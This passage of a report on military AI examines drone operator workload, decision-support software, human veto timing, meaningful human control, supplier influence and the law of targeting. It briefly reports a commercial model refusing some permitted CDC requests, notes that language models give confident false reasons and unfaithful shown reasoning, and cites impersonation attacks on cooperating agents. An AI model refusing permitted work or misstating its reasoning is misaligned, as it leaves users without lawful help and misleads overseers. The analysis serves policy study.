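Hegseth said that Project Agincourt would move decisions and money closer to frontline units. He was talking about buying and adapting equipment, and about connecting its users with its manufacturers, but this could also affect decisions in combat. A unit that can alter its drones' software could choose what they do when the control link fails, to suit the local terrain and population. A central command that buys one standard product in large numbers could set the same response for every unit.

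The Army has ordered the creation of a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that the order, dated 1 October, also puts a single office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. A platoon's drone could then have settings chosen by its manufacturer, an Army purchasing office, a four-star command and the platoon's own operator. After a crash or a mistaken attack, investigators would have to find out who chose the relevant setting.

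## What does machine-assisted command demand of personnel?

Uncrewed vehicles and planning software can reduce the number of people an army needs, but those who remain often have harder jobs. Operators supervise machines and step in when one fails. Staff officers check the software's work, and commanders have to know when to reject it. The evidence is strongest for operators, because researchers can measure their work in a simulator.

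### Operators: how many vehicles per person?

A crew could fly up to three Global Hawk reconnaissance drones from one control station, but the work took four people, who handled communication, mission planning, image analysis, and command and control. Rauschert (2013) points out in *Kognitives Assistenzsystem zur Führung unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge in bemannt-unbemannten Flugmissionen* that this was still less than one aircraft per person.

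Fan-out is the number of uncrewed vehicles one operator can handle at once. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

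If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator attends to one drone while the other four fly alone, and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

Real operators can't keep to such a perfect schedule. Two drones may need help at the same moment, or the operator may not notice that one is in trouble. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) therefore added the time a drone waits for attention to the interaction time. If each drone in the example also waits 30 seconds, the answer falls to 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

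They then measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each person used one of four levels of software help to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. At the highest of these, level 6 on the ten-step scale, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 percent at the highest level of automation and by as much as 67 percent at other levels. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Software that suggested ways to even out the workload later in the mission backfired, because participants kept trying to perfect the schedule while drones that needed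 attention waited. In the harder sessions they could not control even four drones effectively. Only three people tested each level of automation, so the comparison between levels is weak.

Other studies differ widely on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed put the limit at anywhere from one to 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and a colleague found the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight, but its own experiments found no such plateau for some tasks. *FleetScape* (2026) timed people supervising inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of the interactions were take-offs that took 5 seconds, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds. From these times, the basic formula gives a limit of nine to 12 drones, with no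 allowance for waiting.

In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that the older formulas are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up what the robot can do alone with how the person divides attention. A model with separate measures of the two made better predictions in three experiments.

#### Claims about swarms

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that an operator can direct many more vehicles by giving one command to a whole group. In the example above, an operator who could handle five drones could instead handle five groups of six, or 30 drones, but would give up decisions about each one. Perkins found that controlling groups also makes it harder to observe and direct any single member.

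Recent claims about combat drones fit this pattern. Auterion (2026), which sells swarm software, announced in January that one operator had destroyed three targets with three drones at a range in Florida. People managed well over three in simulators two decades ago, although the Florida drones carried live warheads.

In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer has flown more than 100 missions, usually with three to eight drones and in tests with up to 25, according to The Decoder. The operator chooses an area and authorises an attack once a target has been identified, and the software determines which drones strike and when. This reduced the crew for a strike from nine people to three. On a usual mission, that is still fewer than three drones per person.

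Most cheap attack drones still need one operator each, according to a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports that Swarmer says it aims to replace all drone operators, but that nobody she covered would predict when that might happen.

#### A different job from flying

Someone who supervises several aircraft on a screen needs different skills from someone who flies one. *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* (2011), a technology assessment for Germany's parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag, concluded that drone operators need "deutlich andere Fähigkeiten" (markedly different abilities) from pilots. It was arguing for separate training and licensing rules, and did not measure the difference.

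Accident records also suggest that operating drones has its own difficulties. Rauschert cites a study of 310 American military drone accidents, in which human error played a part in 21 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the type of drone. The kinds of error varied with the design of the controls and the automation, so better training could not have prevented them all.

Operators may also have to train the software. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes soldiers supplying pictures of battlefield objects so that a swarm can learn to tell friendly forces from enemy ones. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called this "a mammoth task". Soldiers who supply the pictures also have some influence over what the swarm will later identify as a target.

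### The irony of automation

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this affects operators in process industries, such as chemical plants. An operator who normally only watches has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. These are also the tasks operators practise least, because the machine usually does them. Manual skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner.

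Taking over also requires knowing the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator supervising eight drones may have only seconds to do the same when one needs help.

Laboratory research has found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Calling a supervisor may not help either, since the supervisor is probably just as out of practice. In a military chain of command, several echelons could be out of practice at once.

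Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. In *Der Einsatz autonomer Waffensysteme aus psychologischer Perspektive*, Schaub (2020) applies this to soldiers. He argues that the more reliable a weapon is, the less practice its operators get, because they seldom have to intervene. He bases this on Bainbridge's work and offers no measurements of soldiers. The Patriot crews who had lost their skill at tracking aircraft are a military example, although the Army's narrow training was as much to blame as the automation.

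### Strain on drone crews

Drone operators far from the front are safe from enemy fire but still see the effects of combat. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, cites a large study in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months. According to the review, the disorder is about as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, and sometimes more common. Operators report flashbacks to strike footage, emotional numbness, and guilt about killing from a distance.

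The 8.2 percent figure is uncertain, because estimates differ between studies and the review gives no margin of error. The comparison also depends on which combat troops the researchers chose. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that remote warfare is like a video game for the people who conduct it. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli operators, suggests that being physically distant but mentally on the battlefield can cause stress and a feeling of helplessness, which could affect their work.

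Fan-out formulas leave out this strain. An operator who can supervise eight drones in a 30-minute test may not be able to do it every day for a year, especially if the work includes watching people die.

### Assistance that reduced time pressure

Rauschert tested software designed to help without taking over most of the work. Eight participants commanded a simulated transport helicopter while directing several drones. The software reminded them of urgent tasks they had left undone and offered suggestions if they asked. For four of them, it could also stop a drone on its own before the drone flew into range of enemy air defences.

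| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, as points in a workload score out of 100 | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| Typical (median) delay before planning an urgent drone task | 51 seconds | 35.5 seconds |
| Longest such delay | 807 seconds | 305 seconds |
| Typical (median) delay before starting a drone's next task | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Times air defences fired on a drone | 5 | 0 |
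| Score on questions about the situation | 90% | 95% |

Perceived time pressure fell by about 40 percent, but other parts of the workload, such as mental effort and frustration, hardly changed. Participants acted on 55 of the 74 reminders. They seldom asked for suggestions, and some said that checking a suggested plan was an extra task. Bainbridge described a similar result from an earlier study, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

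The exact figures are not reliable because there were only eight participants. But the reminders addressed the main cause of delay that Cummings and Mitchell had found, operators' failure to notice problems, while leaving the operator to decide what to do. An army that wants to reduce time pressure without weakening its operators' judgement would probably do better to start with reminders than with finished plans.

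### Staff officers: learning and checking

A junior intelligence officer who has compared a hundred old target files with recent imagery knows how such files go out of date. If software does the comparison, officers may reach senior posts without that experience. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Headquarters may now rely on such skills too, since many of the officers who check software's target lists learned to compile such lists themselves.

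The loss is easy to exaggerate, because much junior staff work is clerical and teaches little about war. Software could also give officers more practice than the old system did. For instance, a lieutenant could work through 50 past cases in a week and find out afterwards which targets had been valid. Officers may learn more about judgement than before if they spend the time they save comparing sources and arguing about doubtful targets. But if headquarters uses the saving to cut their posts, fewer officers will learn it.

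Smaller staffs also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who handles a target file has a 20 percent chance of noticing that it is out of date. If ten people handle it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 89 percent. With three people the chance falls to 49 percent, and each would have to notice more than half of these errors to match the larger staff.

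In practice, a large staff adds less protection than this, because its members often share the same evidence and rely on one another, as people did before the Uruzgan strike. A small staff could make up some of the difference by giving one officer the sole job of checking targets against a source the software does not use.

That officer would need time to do it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of teams that supervise robots suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. If staff officers are similar, a headquarters that uses software to cut its staff until everyone is fully occupied could lose much of its ability to check. A cell as small as the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises would be particularly at risk.

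### Commanders: knowing when to refuse

Commanders need to know where a system is likely to fail, but they do not need to know how to program. CSET reviewed AI decision support for commanders and identified several weak points. AI tends to fail in conditions that differ from its training data. It predicts physical events, such as the path of a shell, much better than human behaviour, and no amount of data can make an enemy's intentions certain. Language models can also produce false information in a confident tone, with made-up reasons to support it, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a recommendation is right.

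General impressions of a system's ability can also mislead. Nichols cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He recommends that commanders study an AI agent's record task by task, as they would a subordinate's qualifications. This is sensible, but commanders can learn little from a test record about conditions that nobody tested.

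A commander also needs the habit of asking how old the data are, what the software left out, and what has changed since someone set its thresholds. It helps to form a plan first, as pilots do in Dudek's cockpit design. The participants in Rauschert's experiment made their own plans between the briefing and the start of the mission. They clearly used their own judgment, though they may not always have been right. They ignored nine of 20 reminders to plan a drone's next task, in part because their tactical ideas differed from those built into the software. Some kept drones in reserve, for example, while the software was designed to keep every drone busy.

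Refusing a machine's recommendation is harder in a real headquarters, where a superior may be waiting for an answer. A commander who rejects a good target may have to explain why it escaped. If the commander approves a bad target instead, they can say that the software and staff supported the decision. Both are reasons to approve when time is short.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that authority should shift between people and machines during a conflict as its speed and the risk of escalation change. This would let a commander take back decisions when the stakes rise. But Bainbridge's work suggests that someone who has only been watching will need time to understand the situation, which a crisis may not allow. Annett also calls for officers to study human-machine interaction throughout their careers, but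 gives no evidence about what such courses achieve.

CSET suggests that commanders decide in advance when, where and under what conditions their forces may use a system, and prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions change. An officer could then refuse to use a tool by citing an existing order, rather than having to argue the case during a battle. These limits would work only if people noticed when the conditions no longer held.

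### How good are the proposed remedies?

**Training with deliberately faulty systems** would let crews experience rare failures safely. Bainbridge supported using simulators for unlikely events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. She warned against making working equipment fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulator training could have a similar effect. If one recommendation in four is wrong in the simulator but only one in a thousand in the field, crews may learn to reject good advice. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving more than fixed responses.

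The loss of the British Tornado is indirect evidence for training personnel to spot false alarms, but it does not prove that such training would have saved the aircraft.

**Practice without aids** has the clearest rationale because it directly replaces the experience that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time in a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a system normally behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Similarly, a military staff might build one target list a month by hand and compare it with the software's. The comparison would also show some of what the software had discarded. Working by hand is slower, and commanders are least willing to accept delay during a war. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, so armies would still have to find out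 how much practice their own people need.

**Incident reporting** has already made it possible to compare how often human error played a part in accidents across different drone designs, using records of the 310 accidents. CSET recommends that units document AI flaws and user mistakes much as the armed forces already report accidents. But Bainbridge noted that people who collect data on designers' errors are reluctant to publish them, and that people may report some kinds of error more readily than others. Reports also have to reach the people who can act on them, and the Army's test results on Patriot did not reach crew training.

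CSET proposes placing responsible-AI officers in units to teach colleagues about AI, document mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. It bases the proposal on an analogy with existing safety programmes and does not report a trial. The post's value would probably depend on the officer's independence. An officer whose promotion depends on the unit's commander may hesitate to report that the commander relies too much on a favourite system. The duty to report to a higher authority would help, provided the commander could not block the reports.

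CSET also recommends exams for people who use these systems in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. Limiting the exams to that group keeps the proposal practical, since the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols. Regular certification matters because the software and the conditions of its use both change. An exam can show whether an officer knows a system's limits, but it is a weaker test of whether the officer would reject a recommendation while a superior waits. Exercises could test that more directly if instructors sometimes put a bad target at the top of the system's list, gave the officer a minute to decide, and had a senior officer ask why it was taking so long.

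## Can commanders still understand and stop what the system does?

An officer who has a minute to judge a target needs to know why the software chose it and needs a refusal to take effect before the weapon hits. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. The Patriot crew whose missile hit the F/A-18 in 2003 probably did not know that the missile was chasing a friendly aircraft, so a way to stop it would probably have been little use to them.

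### What a commander needs to know

Before acting on a recommendation, a commander needs to know where the information came from, how old it is, how confident the software is, and what it rejected.

Knowing the sources helps a commander judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado might have given less weight to its lack of response if their display had shown that the computer had already taken it into account. Dates can also mislead. In Minab, the target data still described the school as it was before the fence went up. A screen that showed only when the file was last copied could have made that description look current.

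The reliability of a confidence score, like the accuracy of the invented classifier described earlier, depends on how common targets are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives an object an 80 percent chance of being a rocket launcher, and that such scores were right 80 percent of the time on a test range where half of the objects were launchers. A launcher is therefore four times as likely as another object to get this score. In a district where only one object in a hundred is a launcher, the odds that an object with this score is a launcher are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 percent. The software would still display 80 percent unless someone had adjusted it for the district.

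A ranking can also hide how close the alternatives were. If three routes score 71, 70 and 40, the commander loses almost nothing by taking the second, but a list numbered one to three doesn't show that.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, propose attaching a chain of evidence to every recommendation that software makes to Brazilian commanders. They would test a prototype partly by counting how many recommendations arrive with a complete chain. The chain would help an officer find the weak point in a case, but even a complete chain can lead back to a mistake. In Minab, for example, it would have led to an entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which might have reassured an officer in a hurry.

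### Do explanations improve decisions?

Software that recognises objects in pictures usually uses a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can tell directly from those weights why the network gave an object a particular label. Explanation methods partly make up for this.

| Method | What an officer might see | What the officer still does not know |
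|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of the picture that most affected the label | Why those parts led to that label |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have altered the label | Whether other changes would have done the same |
| Similar cases | Training pictures that resemble the object | Whether the resemblance is relevant |
| Written reasons | A paragraph from a language model | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

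Recent language models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and the reasoning they do show may not reflect how they reached an answer.

*Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a position paper from Fraunhofer VVS, a group of German defence research institutes, describes two main uses for explanation methods. Engineers can use them to analyse and strengthen a system before anyone fields it, and operators can use them to find out why it made a suggestion. The first use is easier to defend. An engineer with several weeks and a thousand heat maps might discover that a classifier recognises launchers by the mud on the test range, but an officer with one heat map and one minute probably would not.

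Experiments with civilians suggest that explanations may not help people at the moment of decision. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

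Later work suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its advice much easier to check than doing the task alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in 2023 across five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on bad advice when the design pushed them to think first, for example by making them choose an answer before they saw the AI's. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An army that chooses software by user ratings could therefore pick a version that does less to prevent over-reliance.

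None of these participants faced an enemy, so the size of the effects may not carry over to soldiers. The finding about checking probably does carry over, since time is even scarcer in a headquarters. An officer can check the date of a photograph, or compare the photograph with a newer one, in a few seconds, but a heat map over a grey shape gives the officer little to check. But even useful explanations take time to read. At the pace the US Army hoped to reach with Maven, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each explanation would have 42 seconds left for everything else.

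### When a veto arrives too late

Suppose a weapon will hit its target 40 seconds after launch, and the video shows from the start that something is wrong. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the problem, 25 to understand it, 5 to decide and 5 to send the order to abort.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 10 |
| Understand | 25 | 35 |
| Decide | 5 | 40 |
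| Transmit | 5 | 45 |

The operator reaches the right decision at the moment of impact, and the order arrives 5 seconds later. A veto works only if all four steps together take less time than remains before impact. An instant radio link would not save this target, because reaching the decision takes the full 40 seconds. If a clearer display cut the time for understanding from 25 seconds to 15, the order would arrive 5 seconds before impact, but the weapon might need those seconds to turn away.

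Real delays vary, so an average can mislead. Suppose that noticing takes anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds, with equal probability, and the other steps take as long as before. The average total is still 45 seconds, but the order now arrives in time if the operator notices within 5 seconds, which happens one time in four. With the clearer display, it arrives in time three times in four. For the veto to work every time, the operator would have to understand the problem in less than 10 seconds.

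An operator who supervises several vehicles will usually take longer to notice a problem. If only a superior may order an abort, the superior also needs time to understand the situation and decide. Moving authority up the chain of command can therefore make a workable veto too slow to be useful.

If the operator runs out of time to decide, the weapon fires at level 6 on the ten-step scale but not at level 5. The operator in this example needs 40 seconds to decide, while Cummings and Mitchell's most automated software allowed 30 seconds for an objection.

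People may have enough time to stop a system and still not do so. Aboard the USS Gettysburg, five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. When targets come from a ranked list, an officer often has hours to reject one before anyone launches a strike. In those cases, the obstacle is more likely to be the lack of a reason to refuse than a lack of time.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

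Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" because a person who presses a button without understanding the situation controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) defined the phrase more exactly by setting two conditions, which they adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

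Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Tracing requires that every outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts that they may have to answer for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, and a strike that an officer has approved can still fail both. A torpedo fired at a lone warship in an empty sea might meet both, even if nobody can recall it.

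An officer can test whether a ranked target list tracks the commander's reasons by changing one of them and seeing whether the list changes. Suppose a commander wants to protect a bridge from artillery, but the software ranks targets by how quickly aircraft can reach them. It will then rank a nearby supply lorry above a distant gun that threatens the bridge, so the list does not respond to the purpose of the operation. If the commander adds that a hospital must not be harmed and the ranking stays the same, the list does not respond to that reason either.

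Facts can be tested in a similar way. When a military building becomes a school, it should come off the list. The school in Minab was still listed, even though a surveillance tool had reportedly detected the changes there.

Tracing is difficult because people tend to know different parts of the system. The officer who approves a target knows the situation but may not know the threshold that put the target on the list. The engineer who set the threshold may not know where the army is using it, and the general who ordered the software into service may know neither. An army could meet the condition by training the officer, or by having one commander study and approve the criteria before an operation. If that commander signed without understanding the criteria, investigators could identify who approved them, but the army would not have met the condition.

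The two conditions do not settle whose reasons should prevail when members of a chain of command disagree. On the refugees' road, the lieutenant's tablet responds perfectly to the reasons of the headquarters that set its 80 percent threshold, but not at all to the lieutenant's. That could count as control or a failure of control, depending on whether headquarters or the lieutenant ought to decide.

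### Can designers spread control across the whole process?

Scholars of technology such as Lucy Suchman argue that autonomy belongs to whole arrangements of people and machines rather than to any one part. On this view, a target list depends on everyone who collected the pictures, labelled them, chose the threshold or laid out the screen. Critics conclude that responsibility for the result cannot rest on a single final approval. The Uruzgan strike supports this conclusion, because the captain who authorised it relied on a description that people on another continent had compiled.

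Fraunhofer VVS accepts part of this criticism. Its position paper from 2020 states that a simple yes or no to an AI's proposal is not effective control, because the person must be able to understand and judge the entire situation. But it replies that an army can build control into the whole process, and describes four phases:

1. During development, engineers work with lawyers, ethicists, politicians and the military to write rules of engagement in a language that both people and machines can interpret. They also prepare an assurance case, a structured argument with test results that the system meets its requirements.
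2. A state body then checks the rules, the training data and the models, both separately and together. By this point the models no longer change.
3. Before each mission, military staff set the system's parameters to suit the goal, the surroundings and the rules of engagement.
4. During the mission, the operator can ask why the system did or did not suggest using a weapon.

This answers one important criticism, because several people can share control, and those in the first three phases have far more time to think than an operator with 40 seconds. A lawyer, for example, could insist on a wider margin around hospitals months before anyone needs it.

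The design also depends on knowledge passing from one phase to the next. The Army's test results on Patriot never reached its crews. A state body could approve every model in a system and still miss an error like the one in Minab, because target data change after the approval. Schaub points out that the people who automate a task to remove human error can themselves make mistakes in the design.

Fraunhofer VVS admitted that nobody had yet defined test procedures specific to AI, and that it could not specify the minimum control a person must keep. Its institutes carry out defence research and the paper calls for more of it, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as solvable by research. The four phases also involve four groups of people who could blame one another. To satisfy the tracing condition, an army would still have to find someone who understands how the phases fit together.

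### Limits by echelon and type of task

Another approach is to restrict what software may read and do at each level of the chain of command. Braga and colleagues propose this for software agents in Brazil's navy, army and air force.

| Type of work | What the agent may read | What it may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Logistics, finance and maintenance data that are not sensitive | Gather data and write reports | People, with no automatic effect on operational systems |
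| Strategic | Combined intelligence and high-level plans | Write analyses and scenarios | Generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre | Combine information and propose courses of action | The operational commander |
| Tactical | Live sensor data from one vehicle or unit | Raise alerts and make suggestions | A person directly controls any effect on weapons |

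The agent has the most freedom where a mistake is least likely to kill someone. The limits also provide some protection if an enemy takes over an agent. For example, an agent that can read only one vehicle's sensors would expose less information. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents, such as impersonating one of them, succeeded up to 100 percent of the time where safeguards were inadequate. The proposal also requires every instruction to an agent to come from an authenticated source within the chain of command.

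However, the limits restrict what an agent does much more than how it influences people. An agent that only writes maintenance reports could affect which battalion gets its vehicles repaired first, and therefore which can attack. A strategic agent that makes no decisions could still leave out the one scenario that would have worried the generals.

The rule for tactical work is also too strict for some weapons, because it would rule out the automatic mode that Patriot crews have relied on against ballistic missiles. An army would have to give up that mode or make an exception for some of the most dangerous decisions. The table also gives the lowest echelon the narrowest view. A platoon leader whose agent has access only to one vehicle's sensors will have to ask headquarters about everything else.

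Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype. Their plan for testing one includes measuring how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve its proposals. These figures would help outsiders judge whether approval is meaningful.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual proposal for keeping states in control of commercial AI, would have software automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. This seems prudent, but the people who write the routing rule would have to define "ambiguous", and would therefore determine which echelon decides each such case. The broader their definition, the more cases would go to generals instead of staying with lieutenants.

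### What the supplier controls

All these limits assume that the army controls its own software. Wei and Shu describe several ways in which a commercial supplier can influence military decisions from outside the chain of command. The supplier can do this without bad intentions. It can write restrictions into its contract or train a model to refuse certain requests. An update can change how the model behaves, and the threat of withdrawing the model can give the supplier bargaining power. Investigators may depend on the supplier to explain an error, and officers may gradually stop asking for things that the model does not do well.

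The remedy in *Who Decides When Machines Assist* is to make models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits, keeps records and requires approval, and could switch to another model or return to an earlier version. This is sensible, but its authors have not tested it. They also base it on a framework whose internal methods they keep secret, which is hard to reconcile with their demand that armies be able to audit what they use.

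#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 made the supplier's role a public issue. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a government version since March 2025. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

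On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and designated it a supply chain risk. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

The court record makes it possible to compare that fear with what the company could do. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

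| Possible form of control | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Watching how the military uses the model | Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude |
| Changing or stopping it during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Updating it | A new model has to replace the old one, after tests by cloud providers and the Pentagon |
| Restricting it by contract | Anthropic prohibited two uses but had no technical means of enforcing this |
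| Making it refuse requests | The ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem |

The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said company leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call in real time to get an exception for a prohibited use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any restrictions on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But if exceptions had worked as Michael described, a company executive would have decided those cases, and a phone call could easily have taken longer than the time available.

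Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

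On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It held that the law concerned what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive acts of subversion, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

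The majority's concern makes more sense for refusals than for remote shutdowns. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model. But even an unchanged model can refuse a request that nobody tried during testing, and a commander might discover this during an operation. Other suppliers' models carry the same risk. Contract restrictions are easier to deal with, because commanders can read them beforehand and plan to use something else.

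Both sides said they were defending proper control over force. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Both arguments could be correct, because an elected government can have the right to decide how a model is used and still allow uses that the model cannot perform safely.

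The dispute also suggests roughly how long it takes to replace a model. In early March the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work by October, roughly seven months after the order. A commander who loses confidence in a model during a campaign can't wait that long, and would need a second model that the army had already tested and connected.

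## Which rules say that a human must decide?

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, which would have left the law and the military's own policies as the main limits on its use. No treaty in force expressly requires a human to approve each attack. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Governments have added policies, mostly about weapons that select their own targets.

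### Duties in an attack

The most detailed duties are in Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Its Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
- choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible;
- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

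The article also requires the attacking side to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but the core of these duties still binds them as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as law.

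A computer has no legal duties, so the duty to verify a target stays with people even if software does most of the checking. They may rely on software if that is reasonable, as they have long relied on radar and each other's reports. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this test the reasonable-commander standard. It protects a commander who makes an honest mistake after proper checks.

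The standard is harder to apply when a headquarters holds more data than anyone can read. In the Minab case, the officer who used the target database could say that newer surveillance findings were not available, but that would be harder to argue for the headquarters as a whole.

The pace of work creates a similar problem, because a reviewer can check less in 72 seconds than in 12 minutes. If lawyers look only at what was feasible for the reviewer, a commander can lower the required standard of care by speeding up the work. But Article 57 also covers the people who plan attacks. A superior who assigns 20 reviewers to 10,000 nominations has decided how much checking will be possible, and could have allowed more unless the enemy left no time.

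Article 57 does not specify a rank. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that part of the article bound only commanders of a battalion or larger formation, but it withdrew that declaration in 2005. The British armed forces' legal manual ties the duty to a person's discretion over how to carry out an attack, so the duty can fall on a commander-in-chief, on planning staff or on a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. This nearly matches the duty to real authority, but it leaves out an engineer who set a threshold a year earlier without any particular attack in mind.

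### Does weapons review reach software that only advises?

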